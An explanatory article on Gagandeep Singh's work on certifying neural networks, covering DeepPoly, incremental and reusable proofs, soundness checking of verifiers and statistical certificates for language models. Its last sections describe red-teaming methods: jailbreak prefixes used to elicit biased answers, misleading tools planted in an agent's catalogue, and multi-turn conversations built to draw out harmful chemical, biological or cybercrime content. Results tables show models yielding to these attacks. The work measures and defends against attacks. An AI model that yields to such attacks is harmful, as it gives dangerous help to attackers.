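# Gagandeep Singh's research on verifying and certifying neural networks at the University of Illinois

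## What does it mean to certify a neural network, and how does DeepPoly do it?

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves. "Certifying" a network means much the same thing. Ordinary evaluation runs the network on a set of examples and counts the mistakes. A verifier instead looks for a mathematical proof of a statement such as "no change to this photograph below a certain size alters its label", which also covers images nobody has tried.

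Gagandeep Singh works on such proofs at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and leads its Formally Certified Automation and Learning (FOCAL) Lab. Singh now lists verification, language models and the security of AI agents among the lab's topics. This research goes back to DeepPoly, a verifier that Singh built at ETH Zurich with Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev and published in January 2019. Singh received a doctorate there in 2020 under Püschel and Vechev.

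### What a proof has to cover

Image classifiers can be brittle. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a car, but labels it a bird when every pixel is brightened by 1/255 of full intensity, even though a person would still see a car.

One could try to rule this out by testing, but the numbers are hopeless. The picture consists of 3,072 pixel values. If each may go down one step, stay put or go up one step, there are 3^3072 pictures to try, a number with 1,466 digits. Running the network on a million of them settles a million cases and leaves the rest open. (A network's output is continuous, so a tested picture does constrain pictures close enough to it. How close is close enough is itself something one has to prove.)

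The first step in a proof is to write a specification, a precise statement of which inputs the proof covers and what the network's output must satisfy on them. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on the approach, calls these two parts the precondition and the postcondition. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, meaning that every input satisfying the precondition produces an output satisfying the postcondition.

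The most common specification in this literature is local robustness, which requires the network's classification to stay the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. For images, this region usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a number ε. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so proving robustness means proving that the original class's score minus each of the others stays positive across the region.

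A local robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so each new image needs its own proof. Global properties, which don't refer to any particular test input, would give stronger guarantees, but Singh and colleagues point out that they are hard even to formulate for pictures or text, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning. Robustness also doesn't imply correctness, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

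A verifier is sound if it is never wrong when it reports success, though it may fail to reach an answer. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves or finds a counterexample to every specification it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Completeness can take a lot of computation. Most of the networks below use the ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU has two branches, so an exact method may have to work through a huge number of combinations. Deciding robustness for such networks is NP-complete. At the time of DeepPoly, complete verifiers could not handle more than a few hundred hidden units (the neurons between input and output). DeepPoly gives up completeness so that it can handle larger networks, but it is still sound.

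### Intervals, and what they lose

DeepPoly uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by computing with shapes that enclose all its possible values rather than single values. The simplest such shape is an interval.

Take a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1. It computes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, applies a ReLU to each, and adds the results:

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

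Intervals can be used to bound how large y can get. Before the ReLU, a and b each lie in [−2, 2]. After it, each lies in [0, 2], so their sum, y, lies in [0, 4]. The bound y ≤ 4 is sound because it holds for all of the infinitely many inputs, and computing it takes only a few additions.

The upper bound of 4 is also twice the true maximum of 2. When a and b are both positive, y = a + b = 2·x1, which is at most 2, and when only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. For y to reach 4, a and b would both have to equal 2, but a = 2 needs x2 = 1 and b = 2 needs x2 = −1. Separate intervals for a and b don't capture that both depend on the same inputs. In a network with many layers, this overestimate feeds into the next layer's intervals and grows.

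### DeepPoly step by step

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) address this in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* by keeping only a fixed number of the relations between neurons. Each neuron has an interval [l, u] and two linear expressions in earlier neurons, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it.

DeepPoly loses no precision on weighted sums, because a weighted sum is already a linear expression and serves as both bounds. If a ReLU's input x has u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output is exactly x. DeepPoly loses precision only at ReLUs where l < 0 < u, because the function's graph has a kink in that range and no single line fits it.

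For the upper bound DeepPoly takes the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

For the lower bound, DeepPoly uses either the line 0 or the line x, since the ReLU never falls below either. It picks the one that encloses less area with the upper line. The enclosed triangle has area ½·u·(u − l) with 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) with x, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and x otherwise. For example, a neuron whose input ranges over [−1, 3] gets the lower bound x, which gives an area of 2 instead of 6.

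Keeping both lower lines would give a tighter approximation, but a neuron that adds up p such terms would then have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each combination of lines. Bounding the next layer would require choosing among those. DeepPoly keeps one lower line and one upper line, so each neuron has two constraints however deep the network is. The paper gives similar pairs of bounds for the sigmoid and tanh functions, which are smooth alternatives to the ReLU, and for max pooling.

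Now the example again. Both a and b have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line for ReLU(a) is 0.5a + 1 and the one for ReLU(b) is 0.5b + 1. One could plug in the largest values of these at once and get 4, as before. DeepPoly substitutes the expressions and keeps going until only the inputs remain:

y ≤ (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) = 0.5(a + b) + 2

a + b = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1

y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which gives DeepPoly a tighter bound than intervals. In general, to compute an upper bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper expression and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower expression. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. In this example, DeepPoly can prove the specification y < 3.5, but intervals cannot. DeepPoly fails to prove y < 2.5, which is also true, and the user can't tell from its answer that the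 network satisfies that specification.

This arithmetic begins the running example in the 2019 paper, whose network has another hidden layer and then outputs two class scores. DeepPoly's intervals for the scores are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so they aren't enough to determine which class wins. The verifier then treats the first score minus the second as one more neuron and substitutes its expression back to the inputs. The part common to both scores cancels, leaving a difference between 1 and 4, so the first class wins for every input in the square.

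Back-substitution takes the most computation. For a single neuron, the work grows with the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's size. A user can save time by stopping the substitution before it reaches the input layer, but the bounds will be looser.

The analysis above assumes exact real numbers. Computers round, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, so a bound that holds narrowly in exact arithmetic may fail in the program that calculates it. DeepPoly allows for this by replacing each coefficient with a tiny interval and rounding every lower end down and every upper end up. This protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a sound bound on the ideal network need not hold for the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic. DeepPoly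 was among the verifiers that missed behaviour they had planted in the deployed network.

### The 2019 evaluation

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took the first 100 test images from each and, for each network, dropped the ones it misclassified. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units. The researchers compared DeepPoly with AI2 and Fast-Lin, both published by other teams in 2018, and with its direct predecessor, DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ encloses values in zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that cannot represent the lopsided triangles DeepPoly puts around a ReLU.

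On the smallest MNIST network, DeepPoly was the fastest and most precise of the four methods. DeepZ and Fast-Lin tied on precision, and AI2 trailed on both speed and precision. The remaining comparisons are with DeepZ alone, and DeepPoly did much better on fully connected networks. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the images robust on a nine-layer MNIST network, while DeepZ proved 46%. On a tanh network at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ 1%. On three CIFAR10 networks at ε = 0.001, DeepPoly proved 65%, 53% and 84%, and DeepZ proved 42%, 33% and 64%. DeepPoly was also several times faster on many of these networks. It is more precise partly because tighter bounds in early layers leave fewer later ReLUs whose input straddles zero, and the other ReLUs lose no precision.

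Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, told a less tidy story. DiffAI, a training method that uses abstract interpretation to make a network easier to certify, produced all of the larger ones:

| Network (hidden units) | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ average time | DeepPoly average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
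| MNIST (34,688) | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST (88,500) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR10 (62,464) | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR10 (62,464) | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly was more precise than DeepZ at the larger perturbations, but it took three to ten times as long here, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others and DeepZ's representation makes better use of that sparsity. Singh and colleagues wrote that DeepPoly was always more precise than its rivals on these benchmarks, but DeepZ is a point ahead in the second row and was slightly ahead on some smaller DiffAI networks. That hardly matters, since with at most 100 images per network a point is about one image. It matters more that the 2019 comparison leaves out CROWN, a verifier that Huan Zhang and coauthors published in 2018. CROWN reaches the same precision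 as DeepPoly, as Müller and colleagues later noted. The evaluation makes a good case that DeepPoly's way of bounding a ReLU beats zonotopes, but it doesn't show that DeepPoly was ahead of everything then available.

Because the method is incomplete, a result of "43% proved" leaves the other 57% of the images undecided. Some of them are vulnerable, but on others the network may be robust and the bounds too loose to show it.

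The paper also verifies robustness to rotation, which is harder to specify than a change in brightness. Each pixel of a rotated image is a blend of several old pixels, and the set of all rotations of a picture does not fit well into one box of pixel intervals. Singh and colleagues took a single image of the digit 3, let every pixel vary by 0.001, and then let the image turn by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. Verification failed when they used one box for the whole range. They then split the range into 220 pieces of half a degree, cut each piece into 300 slices to get tight pixel intervals, and ran DeepPoly once per piece. All 220 proofs succeeded, in about eight minutes altogether, and together they prove robustness over the whole range. According to the paper, this was the first verification of robustness to rotations of that kind. Because the test used one image and the smallest network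 in the study, it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

### The limit of one neuron at a time

No convex relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately can improve on DeepPoly's bound of 3 in the example. Consider the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where a = b = 1 and the true output is 2. Any convex shape that encloses the graph of a ReLU with inputs between −2 and 2 must also contain the line joining the graph's endpoints, (−2, 0) and (2, 2). At input 1, that line has a height of 1.5, so the relaxation must allow each neuron to output 1.5, for a total of 3. The literature calls this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

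The way past it is to look at both neurons together. Because a and b come from the same two inputs, the pair (a, b) never leaves a diamond with corners at 2 and −2 on each axis. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, use the same diamond to derive a joint constraint:

2·ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(b) − a − b ≤ 2

The left side of the constraint is a + b if a and b are both positive, a − b if only a is positive, and so on. Each of the four cases corresponds to one edge of the diamond. Rearranging the constraint gives y ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2, which proves that y < 2.5. The bound of 2 is also the true maximum.

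Their verifier, kPoly, does this for small groups of neurons on top of DeepPoly. On a six-layer MNIST network, it raised the number of proofs from 160 to 441, out of 960 correctly classified images, while the average time per image rose from 0.3 seconds to about five minutes. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other activation functions. The results table of *ERAN*, ETH Zurich's public tool that combines these verifiers, lists 510 proofs for PRIMA on the same network and an upper bound of 842. GPUPoly computes DeepPoly's bounds on a graphics processor at least 190 times faster, and handled a 34-layer network of about a million neurons in roughly 35 milliseconds.

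Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even a relaxation that handles all the neurons in a layer jointly and optimally is incomplete for ReLU networks in general. Splitting the input region into pieces and bounding each one separately can restore completeness. The strongest current tools take a similar approach. α,β-CROWN, from Huan Zhang's team at Illinois, won the 2026 competition reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It combines linear bounds of the kind described here with branch and bound, a method that splits a problem it cannot settle whole into cases, bounds each one, and splits further where needed.

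## How can a proof be reused when the network changes, and can the proof be trusted?

A proof about a neural network covers one exact set of weights, and engineers keep changing the weights. They round the weights to fewer bits to make the network faster (quantization), fine-tune the network on new data, or repair it after a mistake. The old proof doesn't apply to the new network, even if the two behave almost identically. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that complete verifiers had to start over after every such change, and they blame the extra computation for developers' continued reliance on test accuracy. In 2023 Singh received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, to work on this problem.

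### Branch and bound on the small example

The earlier example, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) with a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, shows what there is to reuse. DeepPoly's bound was too loose to prove that y < 2.5. Branch and bound proves it by cases:

1. The whole problem gives 3, which fails.
2. If a < 0, then ReLU(a) is 0, so y = ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5b + 1 ≤ 2. This case succeeds.
3. If a ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) is exactly a, so y ≤ a + 0.5b + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This fails, so the verifier splits the case on b.
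4. If a ≥ 0 and b < 0, then y = a ≤ 2.
5. If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

The proof takes five bounding steps and ends in three cases that together cover every input. When a bound fails, the verifier checks whether the worst point is a real counterexample. In step 3 that point is x1 = x2 = 1, where the true output is only 2, so the failure came from the loose bound and the verifier keeps splitting. The method is complete because no approximation remains once every ReLU has been split. But n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases, so the running time depends heavily on which ReLUs the verifier splits first.

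Suppose an update changes a to 1.05·x1 + x2. A verifier that starts from scratch repeats the same five steps and gets 3.05, 2, 3.05, 2.05 and 2.05. A verifier that starts from the three final cases of the old proof takes only three steps and gets 2, 2.05 and 2.05.

This shortcut can't produce a false proof. Whatever the weights are, every input makes a either negative or non-negative, and the same is true of b, so the three cases still cover every input. The verifier also recomputes each bound with the new weights. If the update had broken the property, at least one bound would fail, and further splitting would lead to a counterexample. A badly chosen list of starting cases only makes verification slower.

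### IVAN: storing and trimming the tree of cases

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, stores the splits of the old proof as a tree. The root is the whole problem, and the leaves are the final cases. Since each branch refers to a particular ReLU, the new network must have the same architecture as the old one.

A tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, so if both networks need the same tree, starting from the leaves saves a little less than half of the bounding steps. To save more, IVAN removes splits that helped little. It scores each split by the smaller of the bound improvements in the two new cases. If the score is too low, IVAN deletes the split, keeps the branch whose bound changed less, and discards the other. In the paper's example, a fresh proof takes nine bounding steps, reusing the tree takes five, and reusing the trimmed tree takes three.

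Trimming doesn't always save steps, though, as the small example shows. Splitting on *a* improved one case from 3 to 2 and left the other at 3, so the split's score is 0. IVAN would delete that split and start from *b* < 0 and *b* ≥ 0. The case *b* ≥ 0 then gives 3.05 on the updated network, so the verifier has to split it on *a*. That makes four steps, which is fewer than starting afresh but more than reusing the tree untouched.

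IVAN also uses the scores to reorder later splits. If a case needs more splitting, IVAN combines the verifier's usual rule for choosing a ReLU with each ReLU's average score from the old proof.

Ugare and colleagues proved that the old cases are certain to suffice if the update touches only the last layer and is small enough relative to the old proof's margin. Most updates change many layers, so the practical value of IVAN depends on the experiments. These used five image classifiers, with up to 100 robustness problems for each. The researchers either quantized the weights to 16 or 8 bits or changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The baseline was the same kind of branch-and-bound verifier without a stored tree. The table gives IVAN's speedup, so a number below 1 means that reuse slowed verification down:

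| Network (neurons) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (512) | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional (9,508) | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional (4,852) | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR10, wide (6,244) | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR10, deep (6,756) | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

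The gains shrink as the new network differs more from the old one, and with 10% noise IVAN was slower than the baseline on four of the five networks. The gains also come from a small number of hard problems. On the fully connected network with 16-bit weights, reuse cut the total time for 86 easy problems from 19 seconds to 18, and for 12 hard ones from 160 seconds to 23. Savings are more useful on the hard problems, since the easy ones already took only about a fifth of a second each. One problem went from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup, because trimming cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28.

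IVAN did even better on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Their specifications cover wide ranges of inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one input, and the verifier splits these ranges instead of the ReLUs. IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as the baseline with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights.

The paper motivates incremental verification with fine-tuning and repair, but its experiments cover only quantization and random noise. It also measures IVAN's speedup against the same verifier without reuse, so the results don't show how IVAN compares with β-CROWN, a faster branch-and-bound verifier from 2021 and a forerunner of today's competition winner.

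### Reusing the middle of a proof

FANC, an earlier tool that Ugare, Singh and Sasa Misailovic published in 2022, reuses proofs from incomplete verifiers such as DeepZ. These verifiers have no tree of cases to store, so FANC keeps a template, which is a box of neuron values at a middle layer. The verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives an acceptable output for any values in the box. For a new problem, it computes bounds up to that layer and can stop if they fit inside the box.

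In the small example, one template is "ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) both lie between 0 and 1.2", since their sum is then at most 2.4. Suppose the next problem restricts both inputs to between −0.5 and 0.5. With the updated weights, ReLU(a) is at most 1.025 and ReLU(b) is at most 1. Both are within the template, so the verifier doesn't need to analyse the last layer. If an update also changes the layers after the template, the template needs to be adjusted and checked again, and FANC adds a procedure for that.

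Templates pay off only when one image gives rise to many related problems, such as a small patch that could sit anywhere in the picture. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, a paper that Singh and Misailovic coauthored, worked out when this happens. For a network with L layers, a template at layer k and a share ρ of problems that fit a template, the speedup is

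S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where c is the cost of making and checking templates, as a fraction of normal verification time. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and 60% of the problems fitting, the speedup can't exceed 1.52 even if templates cost nothing. An earlier layer would save more work per match, but fewer problems match there.

The reason lies in the ReLUs whose inputs straddle zero, which are the ones that cost precision. A template that contains a problem's bounds must straddle zero wherever those bounds do. If different problems straddle zero at different neurons, a template that covers them all must straddle zero at all of those neurons, and it soon becomes too loose for the verifier to prove anything from it. Das and colleagues measured how often problems agree on which neurons stay clear of zero, and this predicted the match rate in most cases. On CIFAR10, though, some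 early layers had high agreement and hardly any matches. Networks that had gone through certified training, which optimizes the bounds a verifier can prove, generally had higher match rates than normally or adversarially trained ones. (Adversarial training teaches a network to classify deliberately perturbed examples.)

Their tests used 750,000 problems per network, in each of which an attacker may change a few pixels arbitrarily. The earlier practice was to place one template at each of layers 2 and 3. This made verification up to 1.91 times as fast, but slowed it by as much as 14% where few problems matched a template. Their new tool, FastCert, tests templates on 200 sample problems per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates or turns templates off. It was faster than the fixed choice in 46 of 48 configurations, by a factor of 1.13 on average. On an adversarially trained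 MNIST network, only 0.5% of problems matched at the fixed layers, and verification ran at 0.91 times its normal speed. With FastCert's choice, 89% matched and verification ran at 1.17 times its normal speed.

Reuse usually speeds up verification by a factor of between one and four, far less than GPUPoly gained from a graphics processor. The two can in principle be combined, but given the limit study, templates in their current form seem unlikely to give much more speedup.

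Another kind of reuse keeps the network fixed and changes the question. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), from outside Singh's group, describes a verifier that stores the combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out. In the small example, no input with a < 0 gives y ≥ 2.5, and that remains true if the input range is narrowed. This helps when searching for the largest safe perturbation, because after a failed attempt at a wide radius, the verifier can skip the ruled-out combinations at a narrower one. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to the Marabou verifier and report speedups of up to 1.9 times over Marabou without it.

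Stored conflicts would not be safe to carry over to a changed network. In the old network, no input with a ≥ 0 and b < 0 gives y ≥ 2.5, but if a became 3·x1 + x2, such inputs could bring y close to 4. IVAN avoids this problem by carrying over the list of cases without the conclusions.

None of these exact methods scales to classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023), Ugare, Tarun Suresh and colleagues therefore used randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the smoothed result. The margin is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The original network's results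 can also be reused for a compressed version. If the original assigns a label to 90% of the noisy copies and the compressed network disagrees with it on at most 1% of all copies, the compressed network assigns that label to at least 89%.

### Is the verifier itself sound?

A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it, and verifiers are complicated programs. The original DeepPoly is thousands of lines of C, and people proved its soundness by hand. That proof doesn't cover the changes developers later make to speed up the method.

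Avaljot Singh, Yasmin Sarita, Charith Mendis and Gagandeep Singh designed a small programming language for writing verifiers, which they introduced in *ConstraintFlow* (2024). A user declares what the verifier records for each neuron, states what must be true of those records, and gives a rule for each network operation. For DeepPoly, the records are the interval and the two linear expressions, and what must be true is that the neuron's value lies between them. The whole specification takes 13 lines. (It always uses 0 as the lower line for a ReLU that straddles zero, whereas the DeepPoly of 2019 chooses between 0 and x.)

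The short form makes automatic checking possible. Take DeepPoly's upper line for a ReLU. A solver, a program that decides whether a formula can ever be false, has to settle whether

max(x, 0) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

holds for all l < 0 < u and all x between l and u. It does. If a programmer types x + l in place of x − l, the solver can answer with l = −2, u = 2 and x = 2, where the right side is 0 and the left side is 2.

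Such a check has to cover the infinitely many networks the verifier might be used on. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, solve this with ProveSound, a checking procedure for ConstraintFlow. It represents only the neurons that a single rule involves and leaves their weights and bounds as unknowns. If the rule preserves correct bounds for all values of the unknowns, it does so wherever it is applied in a real network, and the argument can be repeated layer by layer.

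The number of substitutions in back-substitution depends on the network, so the programmer has to supply a statement that should stay true throughout, such as "the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value". ProveSound checks that the statement holds at the start and that one more substitution can't make it false. If the statement is too weak, ProveSound may fail to approve a sound verifier.

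Avaljot Singh and colleagues used ProveSound to check the rules of DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ and several other verifiers. Checking DeepPoly's ReLU rule took under two seconds. Its rule for weighted sums took about 15 minutes for layers of up to 2,048 neurons, and its rule for max pooling over ten values took a little over three minutes. The checks cover networks with any number of layers. ProveSound also confirmed faster variants of DeepPoly, including one that stops back-substitution after two layers, and new rules for operations that existing verifiers didn't support. When the team planted random bugs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, ProveSound found them.

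That is strong evidence for the mathematics of these verifiers, but ProveSound checks a 13-line specification rather than the C or Python code that users run. It also reasons about exact real numbers, so it doesn't address the rounding problems that Szász and colleagues demonstrated. It doesn't yet handle sigmoid and tanh, for which the question may be undecidable, or joint constraints on several neurons like those in kPoly and PRIMA.

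### What does a proof rest on?

A sound verifier can prove that a network is robust even if the network relies on the wrong parts of its input. Debangshu Banerjee, Avaljot Singh and Gagandeep Singh studied this problem in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Their method, ProFIt, starts from "proof features", the intervals that the verifier computed for the neurons in the last hidden layer. Many of these features contribute little to the final margin. ProFIt ranks them by an upper bound on their contribution and searches for a small subset that suffices to prove the property.

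To show what a remaining feature responds to, ProFIt computes how strongly each pixel affects the feature's neuron, averaged over the whole region the proof covers. It then produces a picture in which the influential pixels stand out. Standard methods for explaining a network's decision measure these effects for a single image, which is not enough here because the proof concerns infinitely many.

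The pictures differed with the training method. For normally trained networks, the proofs relied on spurious features, pixels with no clear connection to the object. Training for provable robustness removed the spurious features but also some meaningful ones. Networks whose training combined adversarial examples with provable bounds did best, filtering out much of the noise while keeping features a person would recognize. Which features count as meaningful is partly a judgement made by looking at the pictures, so this comparison is less rigorous than the proofs.

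A proof that relies on spurious features is still valid, but it gives little reason to trust the network on images outside the region the proof covers. Most of the images the network will process fall outside that region.

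## What can be certified about a language model by sampling prompts?

The region is hard even to define for a language model, because questions don't have obvious neighbours the way images do. Brightening every pixel slightly gives a similar image, but changing one word of a question can reverse its meaning.

Singh's group began certifying language models in February 2024 without using DeepPoly's approach. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. Verifiers like DeepPoly lose so much precision on large models that their results are inconclusive. They also need the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. And with so many possible prompts, some will always produce a bad response.

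The last reason is the most fundamental. A more precise verifier would remove the first obstacle, and a company can always verify its own model. But no verifier can prove the statement "no prompt makes this model produce biased text" if it is false. Successful attacks suggest that every model has such prompts, though this has not been proved. A yes-or-no certificate is of little use for comparing models if every model gets a "no".

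The group therefore asks how probable a bad response is when the prompt comes from a stated distribution.

### From a sample to an interval

The recipe has four steps:

1. Define a prompt distribution, a rule that assigns probabilities to prompts or conversations and from which a program can draw them at random.
2. Draw n prompts independently and send each one to the model.
3. Apply a judge, a function that decides whether a response is acceptable.
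4. From the number of acceptable or unacceptable responses, compute an interval for the true probability.

The result is a statistical certificate, an interval that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights.

The group usually computes the interval with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a model answers 12 of 200 questions correctly, or 6%. The method sets the upper limit slightly over 10%, because if that were the true probability, the model would get 12 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. It sets the lower limit slightly over 3%, because if that were the true probability, the model would get 12 or more right only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore about [0.03, 0.10]. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if one repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of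 the intervals would contain the true probability.

Now suppose that a model gives no harmful response to 50 prompts. The upper limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)^50 = 0.025

which is 0.071. Fifty clean responses are thus compatible with a model that fails on one prompt in 14. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, one needs roughly 37,000 prompts without a single harmful response. Even at that rate, a service that answered a million such prompts a day could produce a hundred harmful responses daily.

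This is the same arithmetic as the margin of error in an opinion poll. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a certificate specifies the distribution of prompts being sampled, so its interval also covers prompts from that distribution that nobody has tried. A DeepPoly proof covers every image in its region, but a certificate that 99% of responses are acceptable allows some failures and doesn't identify the prompts that cause them. It also doesn't apply to prompts outside the distribution.

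### Bias, and the judge's mistakes

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues built LLMCert-B to certify the absence of counterfactual bias, which is a change in the substance of a model's answers when only the demographic group in the prompt changes. For example, one prompt might ask for a sentence about a male engineer and another for a sentence about a female engineer. The program puts the same random prefix before both and compares the responses. The prefixes are random strings of word fragments, shuffled mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), or slightly perturbed jailbreaks. Each certificate covers one set of prompts with one kind of prefix, so it is still local, rather like a robustness proof for a single image.

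The researchers certified nine models, using 50 samples per certificate. On 250 gender examples, GPT-4 was unbiased 99.9% of the time after an unmodified jailbreak. With the mixtures, its bounds on the probability of an unbiased response averaged [0.80, 0.96]. The average bounds were [0.22, 0.42] for Mistral-7B and [0.92, 1.0] for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's result is close to the best that 50 samples allow, since the lower bound is 0.93 even when all 50 responses are unbiased. The GPT-4 result is a good argument for the method, because a test with only the famous unmodified jailbreak would have missed the variants that still worked.

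The interval, however, bounds the probability that the judge approves a response, which may differ from the probability that the response is fine. LLMCert-B's detector for the gender examples agreed with people in 76% of cases. If a judge misses a fifth of biased responses and never flags an unbiased one, a model that is biased half the time will appear biased 40% of the time, and more samples will only narrow the interval around that wrong number. A gap of a few points between two models in this study could easily come from the detector's errors. The judges also count a refusal as unbiased, so a model that declines to answer can get a good certificate.

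The group has applied the same method to other behaviour. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh bounded the probability that a model correctly answers questions built from networks of linked facts, first in *QuaCer-C* (2024) and later in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) added misleading tools to an AI agent's catalogue over ten rounds and found that, in the hardest settings, the agent had at most about a 20% probability of choosing a suitable tool in all ten.

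### C3LLM: drawing whole conversations

A user who wants dangerous instructions can approach the subject over several turns, with each question looking fairly innocent. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) built C3LLM to bound the probability that such a conversation succeeds. They described it in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers took 68 scenarios from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Of these, 28 concern chemical and biological dangers and 40 concern cybercrime. For each scenario, three language models wrote milder questions around a person or book connected with the subject, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They then linked the questions into a graph. Two questions are neighbours if their similarity in meaning, on a standard measure, is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that they are related but not near-duplicates.

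A conversation is a sequence of five different questions from the graph. The researchers drew conversations in three ways:

- **Random node:** The questions come in random order, whether or not they are neighbours. In the experiments, each has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak in front of it, so about two thirds of the conversations contain at least one.
- **Graph path:** Each question is a neighbour of the one before, which keeps the conversation coherent. The program builds the path backwards from its last question. In one version that question can be any of the 100, and in the other it must be close to the harmful request.
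- **Adaptive with rejection:** The next question depends on the model's reaction. After an answer, neighbours closer to the harmful request get 2.5 times the weight of the others, and after a refusal the weights swap. If a question has one closer and one more distant neighbour, the closer one comes next with probability 71% after an answer and 29% after a refusal.

GPT-4o served as the judge. A conversation counts as catastrophic if at least one of its five responses gives away what the harmful request was after. Each certificate rests on 50 conversations with one model, in one scenario, under one distribution. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 cybercrime scenarios:

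| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Path, any ending | Path ending near the target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
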